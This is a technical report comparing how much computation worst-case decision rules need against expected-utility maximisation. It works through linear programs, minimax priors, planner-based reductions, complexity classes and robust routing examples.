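# The computational cost of worst-case decision rules compared with expected-utility maximisation

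## The two decision rules and what it means for one to be cheaper

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options whose results are uncertain. Under its standard rule, expected-utility maximisation, the decision maker assigns a probability to every way the world might work, uses those probabilities to average the value of each option's results, and chooses the option with the highest average. Worst-case rules do without some of the probabilities. The decision maker lists the ways the world might work, finds the worst one for each option, and chooses the option whose worst case is least bad. Philosophers and economists have long argued over which rule is rational. A separate question is how much computation each rule takes, which determines whether anyone can follow it on a problem of realistic size.

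The rivalry between the two rules draws on a distinction from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as insurers measure how often houses burn down. He wrote that such uncertainty is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". He used "uncertainty" only for the kind nobody can measure, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

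### The rules

A model here is a complete probabilistic description of how outcomes depend on actions. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and $U(a,m)$ is the expected utility of action $a$ if model $m$ is correct.

The best-known case for averaging over everything comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. His system, as Gaifman and Liu (2018) summarise it in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, starts from a person's preferences over acts, where an act is a function from states of the world to consequences. If the preferences obey certain postulates, they determine a probability distribution and a utility assignment, and the person ranks acts by expected utility. With a prior $\pi$, meaning a probability distribution over models, this gives the Bayesian rule:

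$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \sum_{m} \pi(m)\,U(a,m).$$

After an observation, the decision maker updates $\pi$ and applies the rule again. Savage's theorem does not address how much computation this takes. *Decision Theory*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, points out that rational people need only act as if they maximised expected utility. The theory does not propose that anyone actually carry out the maximisation.

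Abraham Wald brought worst-case reasoning into statistics. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, set procedures that minimise an average risk beside procedures that minimise the maximum risk ("risk" here means expected loss and has nothing to do with Knight's usage). Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility with non-unique prior*, later did for the worst case what Savage had done for the average. They weakened one of the classical axioms, so that mixing two acts with the same third act must preserve their ranking only when that third act has a constant result. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion: someone indifferent between two acts likes a mixture of them at least as well as either. Preferences that satisfy their axioms behave as if the person held a closed convex set of probability distributions and judged each act by its lowest expected utility over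 the set. For a set of models $M$, the robust rule is

$$\text{choose } a \text{ to maximise } \min_{m\in M} U(a,m).$$

Other names for it are maximin expected utility and Γ-maximin.

Savage himself supplied a variant. Under minimax regret, which goes back to Savage (1951), in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, the decision maker looks at how far each action falls short of the best action available under each model:

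$$\text{choose } a \text{ to minimise } \max_{m\in M}\Big[\max_{a'}U(a',m)-U(a,m)\Big].$$

Two actions and two models are enough to pull these rules apart.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action a | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Action b | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Let $p$ be the prior probability of model 1. Action a then has expected utility $10p+2(1-p)=2+8p$, and b has $4p+6(1-p)=6-2p$. These are equal at $p=0.4$, so the Bayesian rule selects b when $p$ is below 0.4 and a when it is above. If the decision maker must choose a single action, the robust rule selects b, which guarantees a value of 4 (randomising between the two can raise the guarantee). Minimax regret selects a, because a falls at most 4 short of the best action under the true model, while b can fall 6 short.

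The robust choice does not depend on how likely model 1 seems. Somebody 95 per cent sure of model 1 would expect 9.6 from a and 4.1 from b, but would still choose b under the robust rule. Defenders reply that a person in Knight's position has no such probability to use. Savage was unconvinced, and in the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

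### What "hard" means

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the length of its description, taking the slowest instance of each length. This worst case over instances is unrelated to the worst case over models that a worst-case decision rule uses, and expected-utility problems have slow instances too. This report uses four complexity classes.

- Polynomial time: a fixed power of the description's length bounds the running time. Example: finding the shortest route between two towns on a road map.
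- NP-hard: at least as hard as every problem of searching for a solution that one could check quickly. Example: finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.
- #P-hard: at least as hard as counting all such solutions. Example: computing the probability that two towns stay connected when each road between them may fail independently.
- PSPACE-hard: at least as hard as everything a computer can work out with polynomial memory, however long it takes. Example: deciding whether the player to move can force a win in the board game Hex, on a board of any size.

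Nobody has proved that the last three can't be solved in polynomial time, though hardly any researchers expect a fast method for them. Hardness also describes a class of problems as a whole, and many individual shortest-tour problems are easy.

Evaluating a given policy can take far less computation than finding the best one. A policy is a plan that says which action to take after each possible history. Suppose the decision maker sees ten yes-or-no signals and then picks one of two actions. There are 1,024 possible histories and so $2^{1024}$ policies, a number with over 300 digits. Computing the expected utility of one policy under one model means summing 1,024 terms. Finding the best policy under a single known model takes little more work, because the decision maker can pick the better action after each history separately. This may not work under the robust rule, because the worst model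 depends on the whole policy. Changing the action after one history can change the worst model, and with it the best action after another history. For some sets of models, the decision maker can still choose each action separately.

The amount of computation needed also depends on whether the answer must be exact. Choosing items to maximise their total value under a weight limit is NP-hard, but a program can get within one per cent of the best value in polynomial time. Other problems are hard even to approximate. A proof that the exact optimum is hard to find therefore does not settle whether a near-optimum is easy to find.

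### A short list of actions

The simplest case has a handful of actions, finitely many outcomes whose probabilities do not depend on the action, and a set of models that linear inequalities describe. Such a set is polyhedral, a solid with flat faces. A model is then a list of probabilities $p(\omega)$, one for each outcome $\omega$, and an action is a list of payoffs $f(\omega)$. The decision maker states beliefs as lower bounds $\ell_i$ on the expected values of some quantities $g_i$; "outcome 1 has probability at least 0.25" is one such bound. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2021), in *Improving and benchmarking of algorithms for Γ-maximin, Γ-maximax and interval dominance*, write the worst case of one action as

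$$\min_{p}\ \sum_\omega f(\omega)p(\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_\omega g_i(\omega)p(\omega)\ge \ell_i\ \text{ for all } i,\quad \sum_\omega p(\omega)=1,\quad p(\omega)\ge 0.$$

This is a linear program, a problem of minimising a linear expression under linear constraints, and computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time. Applying the robust rule means solving one such program for each action and then comparing the results.

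Suppose that, in the running example, outcome 1 is certain under model 1 and outcome 2 is certain under model 2. The decision maker now rules out both extremes and keeps the models that give outcome 1 a probability $w$ between 0.25 and 0.75. The program for a minimises $2+8w$ and returns 4, at $w=0.25$. The program for b minimises $6-2w$ and returns 4.5, at $w=0.75$. The worst-case rule therefore still chooses b, with a higher guarantee than before.

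Every linear program has a twin, its dual, which approaches the same value from the other side. Here the dual looks for the largest constant $\alpha$ such that the action pays at least $\alpha$ plus a combination of bets that the stated beliefs already make acceptable:

$$\max_{\alpha,\ \lambda\ge 0}\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha+\sum_i \lambda_i\,(g_i(\omega)-\ell_i)\le f(\omega)\ \text{ for all } \omega.$$

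For action a, the answer is $\alpha=4$ plus eight units of a bet that pays 0.75 on outcome 1 and loses 0.25 on outcome 2. Together they pay 10 on outcome 1 and 2 on outcome 2, the same as a. The bet has a non-negative expected value under every model in the set, so a is worth at least 4 under every model, which a reader can check by hand.

Nakharutai and colleagues use a method that improves solutions to both programs at once. Once those solutions satisfy their constraints, the dual value lies below the true worst case and the other program's value lies above it, and the computer stops when the gap falls under a chosen tolerance. In practice, then, even the "exact" robust rule has a small error, which is less than the tolerance. Their refinements include tests that let the computer stop before it has finished every program. In simulations, these sped up the search when there were no more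 stated bounds on belief than actions and outcomes, but not when there were far more bounds.

A Bayesian decision maker with a single probability distribution only has to compute one weighted sum per action. This takes less computation than solving a linear program, but both can be done in polynomial time, and for a short list the difference will rarely matter.

The robust rule is one of several that work with sets of probabilities. Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compared them on the toss of a coin whose probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7. Six options pay, on heads and tails respectively, (4, 0), (0, 4), (3, 2), (0.5, 3), (2.35, 2.35) and (4.1, −0.3). With a single probability of heads, the Bayesian choice is option 2 below 2/5, option 3 between 2/5 and 2/3, and option 1 above 2/3, so an arbitrary pick from the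 permitted range settles the decision. The other rules give these results, with the number of linear programs each needs for $n$ options:

| Rule | Which options it keeps | Coin example | Linear programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Γ-maximin (the robust rule) | Highest worst-case expected utility | 5 | $n$ |
| Interval dominance | Best case at least as high as every option's worst case | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | $2n$ |
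| Maximality | No other option is better under every model | 1, 2, 3, 5 | $n^2-n$ |
| E-admissibility | Best under at least one model | 1, 2, 3 | $n$, with $n$ extra constraints each |

Every count is polynomial. Option 5, which gives 2.35 for certain, has a worst case 0.07 better than option 3's, so the robust rule chooses it. But for every probability of heads, some other option has an expected utility of at least 2.4, so no Bayesian would choose option 5. The robust rule is therefore not always equivalent to a Bayesian rule with a pessimistic prior, at least when the decision maker cannot randomise. Troffaes also warns that the rules' computational demands diverge when decisions come in sequence. Dynamic programming, which solves a plan backwards one step at a time, saves an exponential amount of computation, but it fails for interval dominance, which seemed to need little computation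 for a single decision.

### Three comparisons

"Is the worst case cheaper to compute than the average?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ.

One comparison is between the robust rule and expected-utility maximisation under a single known model. When the set of models has only one member, the two rules are the same, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. A program that can handle every set of models can therefore handle a single known model. On this comparison the robust rule is never easier as a class of problems, and the only question is how much harder it is.

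Comparing the robust rule with expected-utility maximisation under one known model leaves out the work of handling uncertainty about the model. A fairer comparison gives the Bayesian a prior over the same models. With a short list of models, both rules start from the same table of expected utilities, and averaging a row takes about as much computation as finding its smallest entry. With a polyhedral set, the robust rule can take less computation. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the set needs its centre of gravity, which is #P-hard in general to compute exactly from the inequalities, whereas the robust rule needs only its linear programs. Random sampling finds the centre approximately in polynomial time, so this advantage applies only to exact computation. In decisions over many steps, the Bayesian must also update the weights on the models after each observation, and a good plan has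 to allow for what the decision maker will have learned by each later step.

The robust rule takes the worst model but still averages over the outcomes within it, so it differs from a rule that looks only at the worst outcome. Suppose action a's expected utility of 10 under model 1 comes from an even chance of 0 and 20. Its worst-case expected utility is still 2, but its worst outcome is now 0 or lower. The two rules agree when the set of models contains every probability distribution over the outcomes, which Troffaes calls complete ignorance. Otherwise, finding the worst outcome can be much easier because it requires no probabilities. In the road network above, computing the probability that two towns stay connected is #P-hard, but a program can check in polynomial time whether some set of three road failures would cut them off from each other.

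## Using one rule to compute the other

A program written for one rule can sometimes be used to compute the other. Computer scientists call this a reduction and use it to rank problems by difficulty. If a program for the worst-case rule can also solve every expected-utility problem, the worst-case rule can't be the easier of the two to compute. Reductions exist in both directions here. It is trivial to compute expected utility exactly with a worst-case program. Using an expected-utility program to make a worst-case choice gives an approximate answer, can take hundreds of calls to the program, and requires conditions that many decision problems don't meet.

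### From the robust rule to expected utility

When the set of possible models has one member, the worst-case rule and expected-utility maximisation are the same, so every hardness result for expected utility under a known model also holds for the worst-case rule. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument for a decision maker who faces a finite list of possible environments. Each environment is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a multi-step problem in which the decision maker sees the state only through imperfect signals. The list may contain one environment, so known lower bounds for a single POMDP also apply to the multi-environment problem.

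The argument requires an input format that can describe a set containing a single model. A list of models can do this, and so can linear inequalities, since two of them can fix a probability at exactly 0.3. But if the user can enter only the possible outcomes, and the set always contains every probability distribution over them, then no input with two or more outcomes describes a single model. The robust rule only has to find worst outcomes in that case, so the argument does not apply to the three-failure check on the road network.

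So far, the comparison has been with expected-utility maximisation under a known model. For a decision made once, it extends to a Bayesian with a prior over models. Averaging the models with the prior's weights gives a single model under which every action has the same expected utility as under the prior. If the format can express that averaged model, a robust program can handle the prior as well. In decisions over many steps, where the Bayesian learns along the way, the average of several simple models may not be simple.

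### The least favourable prior

The opposite reduction relies on randomising. Let $\sigma$ be a lottery over actions and $\pi$ any prior. Then

$$\min_m\sum_a\sigma(a)U(a,m)\ \le\ \sum_m\pi(m)\sum_a\sigma(a)U(a,m)\ \le\ \max_a\sum_m\pi(m)U(a,m).$$

The first inequality holds because the smallest number in a list can't exceed a weighted average of the list, and the second because an average over actions can't exceed the best action. So no lottery guarantees more than a Bayesian can expect, whatever the Bayesian's prior. Von Neumann's minimax theorem closes the gap. With finitely many actions and models, the best lottery and the worst prior give the same number:

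$$V=\max_\sigma\min_m\sum_a\sigma(a)U(a,m)=\min_\pi\max_a\sum_m\pi(m)U(a,m).$$

The prior that attains the minimum on the right is the least favourable prior.

In the running example, a yields 10 under model 1 and 2 under model 2, while b yields 4 and 6. Choosing a with probability $q$ gives an expected payoff of $4+6q$ under model 1 and $6-4q$ under model 2. Both equal 5.2 at $q=0.2$, so randomising raises the guarantee to 5.2 from 4, the best that a single action offers. With a prior of 0.4 on model 1, the two actions tie in expected utility, and each is again worth 5.2. Any other prior makes one of them worth more than 5.2.

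The least favourable prior gives the value of the robust rule and the actions the lottery may use, but the decision maker still has to find the proportions. At a prior of 0.4, the Bayesian is indifferent between a and b and may choose a outright, which has a worst case of 2. The lottery's guarantee also assumes that the true model does not depend on the result of the draw. If an opponent picks the model after seeing which action came up, the lottery is worth $0.2\times2+0.8\times4=3.6$, which is less than b gives alone.

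The identity also removes an oddity in Troffaes's coin example, where the robust rule chose option 5, a certain 2.35, although no probability of heads makes that option best. A decision maker who can randomise does better by choosing option 2, which pays 0 on heads and 4 on tails, with probability 0.2, and option 3, which pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, with probability 0.8. The expected payoff is then 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. The least favourable probability of heads is 2/5, where a Bayesian is indifferent between options 2 and 3 and rejects option 5. The robust rule departed from every Bayesian rule only because Troffaes compared single options.

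Bovy and colleagues carry the identity over to plans with many steps. Take $n$ environments, and let a random draw settle which one holds before the first step, out of the decision maker's sight. This is a hidden mixture. It is itself a POMDP, whose state consists of the original state plus the number of the environment in force. Now suppose that a family $D$ of policies contains a deterministic optimal policy for every hidden mixture of environments of some type. According to their proposition, some optimal robust policy is a lottery over at most $n$ members of $D$. Writing $V_i(d)$ for the value of policy $d$ in environment $i$, the proof is a chain of equalities:

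$$\max_{\sigma}\min_i V_i(\sigma)=\min_{\pi}\max_{d}\sum_i\pi_iV_i(d)=\min_{\pi}\max_{d\in D}\sum_i\pi_iV_i(d)=\max_{\sigma\ \text{over}\ D}\min_i V_i(\sigma).$$

The two outer steps follow from the minimax theorem, and the middle step holds because $D$ contains a best reply to every prior. A policy affects the guarantee only through its $n$ values, one per environment, so linear programming shows that a lottery over at most $n$ policies can achieve the best guarantee. If the members of $D$ have short descriptions, a search for a robust policy needs to find only $n$ short policies, and a linear program then computes the probability of each.

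### Finding the lottery with a Bayesian planner

The identity does not show how to find the worst prior. *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1996) analyses a method for repeated games that finds it by trial and correction. The method needs a Bayesian planner, a program that takes a prior and returns the action or policy with the highest expected utility. Assume all payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

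1. Give each of the $n$ models a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum and pass the result to the planner as a prior. The planner returns an action $a_t$.
3. Multiply the weight of each model $m$ by $e^{-\eta U(a_t,m)}$, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size. Models under which the action does well lose the most weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for $T$ rounds. Then draw one of $a_1,\dots,a_T$ at random, each with probability $1/T$, and carry it out.

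In the running example, with payoffs divided by 10, the weights start at one half each. The prior on model 1 is above 0.4, so the planner returns a. The payoff of a is 0.8 higher under model 1 than under model 2, so the update multiplies the odds of model 1 by $e^{-0.8\eta}$. Once the prior falls below 0.4, the planner returns b, whose payoff is 0.2 higher under model 2, and the odds of model 1 rise by a factor of $e^{0.2\eta}$. Four rounds of b undo one round of a. The prior on model 1 therefore hovers around 0.4, which is the least favourable prior, and the planner returns a in about a fifth of the rounds, which is the probability of a in the robust lottery.

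A short calculation gives the number of rounds. Let $E_t$ be the expected payoff of $a_t$ under the prior of round $t$. The planner's answer is the best reply to that prior, and no prior holds a Bayesian below $V$, so $E_t\ge V$. Let $W_t$ be the sum of the weights at the start of round $t$. By a standard inequality of Hoeffding's for quantities between 0 and 1, each round changes $\ln W_t$ by at most $-\eta E_t+\eta^2/8$. The final sum is at least as large as any one model's final weight, including that of the model under which the chosen actions did worst. Putting these facts together gives

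$$\min_m\frac1T\sum_{t}U(a_t,m)\ \ge\ V-\frac{\ln n}{\eta T}-\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

The left side is the value the lottery guarantees. With $\eta=\sqrt{8\ln n/T}$, the shortfall is at most $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$, so reducing it to $e$ takes about $\ln n/(2e^2)$ calls to the planner. For 100 models and a shortfall of 0.1, that is about 230 calls. Increasing the number of models from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number of calls, while reducing the shortfall to 0.01 multiplies it by 100.

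Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, state the reduction for Bayesian planners with a looser constant, under which the same case takes about 920 calls. They also allow the planner to be approximate. If its expected loss is always within a factor $\alpha$ of the smallest possible, the lottery's worst-case loss is within the same factor of the robust optimum, plus an error that shrinks with more rounds. One of their applications is choosing a few people in a network to spread an opinion as widely as possible. Finding the best group is NP-hard even for one known network, but a greedy planner that adds one person at a time always achieves at least 63 per cent of the optimum, both for a single network and for any weighted mixture of networks. With this planner, the reduction gives a lottery over groups whose worst-case spread is at least 63 per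 cent of what the best single group can guarantee, minus the shrinking error.

### Conditions on the planner, the models and the policies

The planner must handle every prior that the updates produce, and one that solves each model separately may be unable to. A route planner can handle mixtures, because an average of several lists of travel times is another list of travel times. But if the models are Markov decision processes, in which the decision maker sees the state, a decision maker facing a mixture of them can't see which process is running. A planner that requires a visible state can't solve that problem. Bovy and colleagues cite results showing that the robust problem over a list of such processes is PSPACE-complete, although each process alone can be solved in polynomial time.

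Mixtures are unnecessary when the costs are concave in the uncertain parameters and the set of possible parameters is convex, because the average of several parameter values then lies in the set and is at least as damaging as a lottery over them. *Oracle-Based Robust Optimization via Online Learning* (Ben-Tal, Koren and colleagues, 2014) makes these assumptions about an optimisation problem whose constraints depend on uncertain parameters. Its method calls the problem's usual solver once per round with the parameters fixed. Between calls, it moves the parameters in the direction that most strains the constraints at the current solution, and at the end it averages the solutions. After about $G^2D^2/\varepsilon^2$ calls, where $D$ is the width of the set and $G$ bounds how fast the constraints change with the parameters, the averaged solution violates no constraint by more than $2\varepsilon$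 anywhere in the set. The method tests whether a given target is achievable, so finding the best target requires a search. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) removes that search by slightly adjusting what the solver does on each call.

Averaging the solutions also works only if the average of two solutions is itself a solution, which is not true of routes or groups of people. In those cases the decision maker has to randomise, and forbidding randomisation can make the problem much harder. Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single solution close to the robust optimum is NP-hard in general, even with an exact Bayesian planner and a modest number of models. They start from the NP-hard problem of picking $k$ sets from a collection so that no two share an element. For each element, they define a loss function that is large when two of the chosen sets contain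 that element, so a single choice has a low worst-case loss only if none of its sets overlap.

In machine learning, solutions can often be averaged even when the problem is not convex. Chen and colleagues trained neural networks to read handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption. They used ordinary network training as the planner, with no proof that it comes near the optimum. Reweighting the corruptions each round gave a lower worst-case loss than training on an equal mixture throughout. After 50 rounds, a network drawn at random from the 50 had an expected loss between 1.25 and 1.31 on its worst corruption, depending on the set of corruptions. Averaging the predictions of all 50 networks reduced this to between 0.19 and 0.34, but the averaged predictor is larger than any single network.

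The number of models affects the work within each round more than the number of rounds. A hundred yes-or-no parameters produce $2^{100}$ models, and an error of 0.1 still takes only about 3,500 rounds, but updating $2^{100}$ weights in each round is infeasible. Ben-Tal and colleagues replace the list of weights with a pessimization oracle, a program that finds the worst parameters for a given solution. They add random noise to its input so that the chosen parameters do not change too sharply between rounds. This method handles parameter sets that are not convex, but it requires cost functions that are linear in the parameters.

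Without some such structure, fast search is not enough. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) consider a game in which each side has $N$ options and a program that instantly finds its best reply to any lottery over the other side's options. Even then, no method can reliably get within a quarter of the game's value in much less than $\sqrt N$ time, which is about $10^{15}$ for $N=2^{100}$. They also give a method that roughly matches this limit. The limit applies to methods that use no information about the game except the programs' answers, so faster methods may exist for particular problems.

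The policy class must also be closed under mixing, which means that drawing one of its policies at random and following it is also a permitted policy. A decision maker who remembers the whole history always meets this condition, because some policy that randomises one action at a time behaves exactly like the initial draw. A decision maker with no memory may fail to meet it. Suppose the best lottery is an even chance of "left, then left" and "right, then right". If the decision maker forgets the draw after the first move and sees nothing that reveals it, tossing a separate coin for each move would produce "left, then right" a quarter of the time. Bovy and colleagues point out that their proposition fails for such restricted classes, so the reduction fails too.

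### Worst outcome, average outcome and worst model

Where these conditions hold, the two rules differ by a moderate number of planner calls. When a short formula describes exponentially many actions, outcomes and models, complexity theory ranks them more finely. Let $x$ be a plan of 100 yes-or-no choices and $y$ an outcome of 100 yes-or-no events, and let a formula $F(x,y)$ determine whether the plan succeeds. A full table of $F$ would have $2^{200}$ entries. For the robust rule, another 100 yes-or-no settings $m$ select the model, and the formula becomes $F(x,m,y)$. If all $y$ are equally likely, the plan's probability of success under $m$ is the share of outcomes that satisfy the formula.

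The classes in this section combine NP, coNP and PP. NP covers searching for a solution that one can check quickly, and coNP covers confirming that no counterexample exists. PP, as *Welfare-Maximizing Pooled Testing (2022)* defines it, contains the questions of whether at least a given fraction of candidates pass a quick check. A superscript stands for an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question in that class in one step. NP$^{\text{PP}}$ therefore covers searching for a solution that one can check quickly with a PP oracle.

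| What the plan must achieve | Checking one plan | Finding a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Success for every outcome | coNP | NP$^{\text{NP}}$ |
| Success for at least a given share of outcomes | PP | NP$^{\text{PP}}$ |
| At least that share under every model | coNP$^{\text{PP}}$ | NP$^{\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}}$ |

The first row is for the rule that depends only on worst outcomes. Finding a plan under this rule means showing that there is an $x$ such that the formula holds for every $y$. Such questions form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes in which each level adds one more alternation between "there is" and "for every".

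Maximising expected utility can be posed as choosing $x$ so that enough values of $y$ satisfy a formula. Monniaux (2022), in *NP^#P = ∃PP and other remarks about maximized counting*, shows that this problem is complete for NP$^{\text{PP}}$, meaning that it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Setting the required share to 100 per cent gives the worst-outcome problem, so the worst-outcome rule is no harder than expected utility. By Toda's theorem, a computer with a PP oracle can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time. Even a contest in which a planner and an opponent each move ten times is therefore no harder, as a class of problems, than a single choice that maximises a probability.

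The robust rule is one level higher in complexity, because it requires both averaging over outcomes and searching over models. Even checking a single plan requires both. *The Complexity of Verifying Loop-Free Programs as Differentially Private (2019)* gives the standard complete problem for coNP$^{\text{PP}}$, which is to decide whether, for every setting of some variables, at most half the settings of the others satisfy a formula. If the formula describes failure, this amounts to checking whether a plan succeeds at least half the time under every model. Choosing the plan adds another search, and *Less Is Harder Than More (2026)* includes a proof that guessing a string and then testing a condition of that kind gives exactly NP$^{\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}}$. From easiest to hardest, the order is therefore worst outcome, expected utility and worst model, although nobody has proved that any of the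 three problems of finding a plan is strictly harder than another.

These differences disappear when decisions have many stages. Suppose the decision maker alternates between making a choice and seeing an event. If an opponent controls the events, deciding whether the decision maker can force success is PSPACE-complete. Papadimitriou (1985), in *Games against nature*, replaced the opponent with chance and asked whether some policy succeeds with at least a given probability. That problem is also PSPACE-complete. A computer can solve either problem by searching the tree of histories one branch at a time. It stores only the current branch and a running value for each stage, which is a maximum for the decision maker's choices, a minimum for an opponent's events, and an average for chance events. The search uses polynomial memory but may take exponential time.

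The same walk covers a set of models if an opponent can openly pick a new model at each stage before chance selects the event. The computer then takes a maximum over choices, a minimum over models and an average over events, and the extra level that the robust rule needed for a single stage disappears. If one unknown model governs all the stages, the model that is worst on one branch may not be worst on another, so the walk gives only a lower bound on what the best policy guarantees.

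## One-off plans with uncertain costs and demands

People who plan deliveries, stock or production often have to commit to a plan before they know the costs or the demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) describes three ways to pose such a problem. Let $x$ be a plan, $Z$ the uncertain quantities, and $\ell(x,z)$ the loss from $x$ if $Z = z$.

| Approach | Choose $x$ to minimise |
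|---|---|
| Stochastic programming | $\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ for one distribution $P$ |
| Robust optimisation | $\max_{z\in\mathcal Z}\ell(x,z)$ over a set $\mathcal Z$ of values |
| Distributionally robust optimisation | $\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]$ over a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions |

Stochastic programming maximises expected utility, with losses in place of utilities. A Bayesian who is unsure of $P$ can average the candidate distributions first, as in any decision made once. Distributionally robust optimisation applies the robust rule, with each distribution as a model. In robust optimisation, as operations researchers use the term, plans are judged only by their worst outcome. This coincides with the robust rule when the loss is linear in the uncertain quantities, because then only their averages matter and $z$ can stand for a list of averages.

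### A budget for bad luck

Suppose a truck can carry a weight $b$, and $x_j$ is the amount of good $j$ on board. A unit of good $j$ should weigh $\bar a_j$ but may weigh up to $d_j$ more. A planner could assume that every good has its highest weight, which is easy to compute and wastes space. Bertsimas and Sim proposed in 2004 that at most $\Gamma$ of the weights deviate fully, and their choice of $\Gamma$ also gives a bound on the probability of overloading. The truck must then satisfy

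$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\max_{z}\Big\{\sum_j d_jx_jz_j:\ \sum_j z_j\le\Gamma,\ 0\le z_j\le 1\Big\}\le b.$$

With 100 goods and $\Gamma=10$, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose which weights deviate. Linear-programming duality avoids listing them. The inner maximum equals the smallest value of $\Gamma\theta+\sum_j p_j$ for which $\theta+p_j\ge d_jx_j$ for every $j$, with $\theta$ and all the $p_j$ non-negative. Any $\theta$ and $p_j$ that meet these conditions give an upper bound on the extra weight, so the planner can add them to the problem as ordinary variables:

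$$\sum_j \bar a_jx_j+\Gamma\theta+\sum_j p_j\le b,\qquad \theta+p_j\ge d_jx_j,\qquad \theta,\,p_j\ge 0.$$

If the possible extra weights $d_jx_j$ are 5, 3 and 1 and $\Gamma=2$, the worst case adds 8. Setting $\theta=3$ and $p=(2,0,0)$ gives the same total. Both the robust problem and the one that constrains the average weight remain linear programs, but for $n$ goods the robust constraint needs $n+1$ extra variables and $n$ extra inequalities, while the average-weight constraint needs none.

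The same argument works for any polyhedral set. *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (Poss, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) lists such problems as solvable in polynomial time when the plan is continuous and the set does not depend on the plan. If the uncertain quantities can take only whole-number values within a polyhedron, the problem becomes coNP-complete in general, because the planner can no longer use linear-programming duality to find the worst case.

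In *Robust Convex Optimization*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) let the uncertain weights range over an ellipsoid instead. If the weights are $\bar a+Pu$ for some vector $u$ of length at most 1, the worst load is $\bar a^{\top}x+\lVert P^{\top}x\rVert$, and efficient algorithms can handle the extra term. They also covered semidefinite programs, in which a symmetric matrix $M$ must satisfy $v^{\top}Mv\ge 0$ for every vector $v$. For each class they studied, they found that either the robust problem or an approximation to it was tractable.

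Exact robust semidefinite programs can be hard even with plain intervals. Let $Q$ be a positive definite matrix and let each entry of $u$ lie anywhere between −1 and 1. By a standard identity for block matrices,

$$\begin{pmatrix}Q^{-1}&u\\ u^{\top}&t\end{pmatrix}\ \text{meets the constraint exactly when}\ u^{\top}Qu\le t.$$

The constraint therefore holds for every $u$ only if $t$ is at least the maximum of $u^{\top}Qu$ over a cube. Finding that maximum is NP-hard, because one special case is dividing a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. So checking even one plan against every $u$ is NP-hard here, although checking it against any single $u$ is fast.

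### The shortest path when travel times are uncertain

A planner can find the route with the lowest expected travel time by replacing each road's time with its average and running an ordinary shortest-path program. Correlations between the roads' times don't affect the result. Finding the route with the lowest worst-case time is just as simple when each road's time can vary separately within an interval, because the planner can set every time to its maximum and run the same program.

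A budget makes the robust problem somewhat larger. Let road $j$ take $c_j$ and possibly $d_j$ more, with at most $\Gamma$ roads delayed. Since a route either uses a road or doesn't, the smallest permitted $p_j$ for a road on the route is $\max(d_j-\theta,0)$, and the worst-case time is the minimum over $\theta\ge0$ of

$$\Gamma\theta+\sum_{j\ \text{on the route}}\big(c_j+\max(d_j-\theta,0)\big).$$

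For a fixed $\theta$, this is an ordinary shortest-path problem. For a fixed route, the objective is a convex, piecewise-linear function of $\theta$ whose slope changes only at the values $d_j$, so its minimum lies at one of those values or at zero. A network of $n$ roads therefore requires solving at most $n+1$ ordinary shortest-path problems.

Suppose one route is a single road that takes 10 units of time and may take 6 more, and another has three roads that each take 4 and may take 3 more. If at most one road can be delayed, the worst-case totals are 16 and 15, so the planner takes the three roads. If all the roads can be delayed at once, the totals are 16 and 21, so the planner takes the single road. Kasperski and Zieliński, in *Robust discrete optimization under discrete and interval uncertainty*, note that the method also works when the ordinary problem is NP-hard but has an approximation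 algorithm. The robust problem can then be approximated within the same factor.

The difficulty changes when a single event affects many roads together. Snow might slow every mountain road while leaving the coast clear. Planners describe such cases with a list of scenarios, each giving a time for every road. *On the robust shortest path problem* shows that two scenarios are enough to make the min-max route NP-hard to find, even in a network only two nodes wide. A chain of five stages, each offering an upper and a lower road, illustrates why. In snow, the upper roads take 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 units of time, and the lower roads take none. In fog, the times for the upper and lower roads are swapped.

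Every route's times then total 30 over the two scenarios. If snow and fog are equally likely, every route has an expected time of 15, so the expected-time planner can take any of them. The robust planner minimises the longer of the two times, which is 15 only if the stages on upper roads add up to 15, as 8 and 7 do. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums is NP-hard, and a fast program for finding the robust route would also solve that problem.

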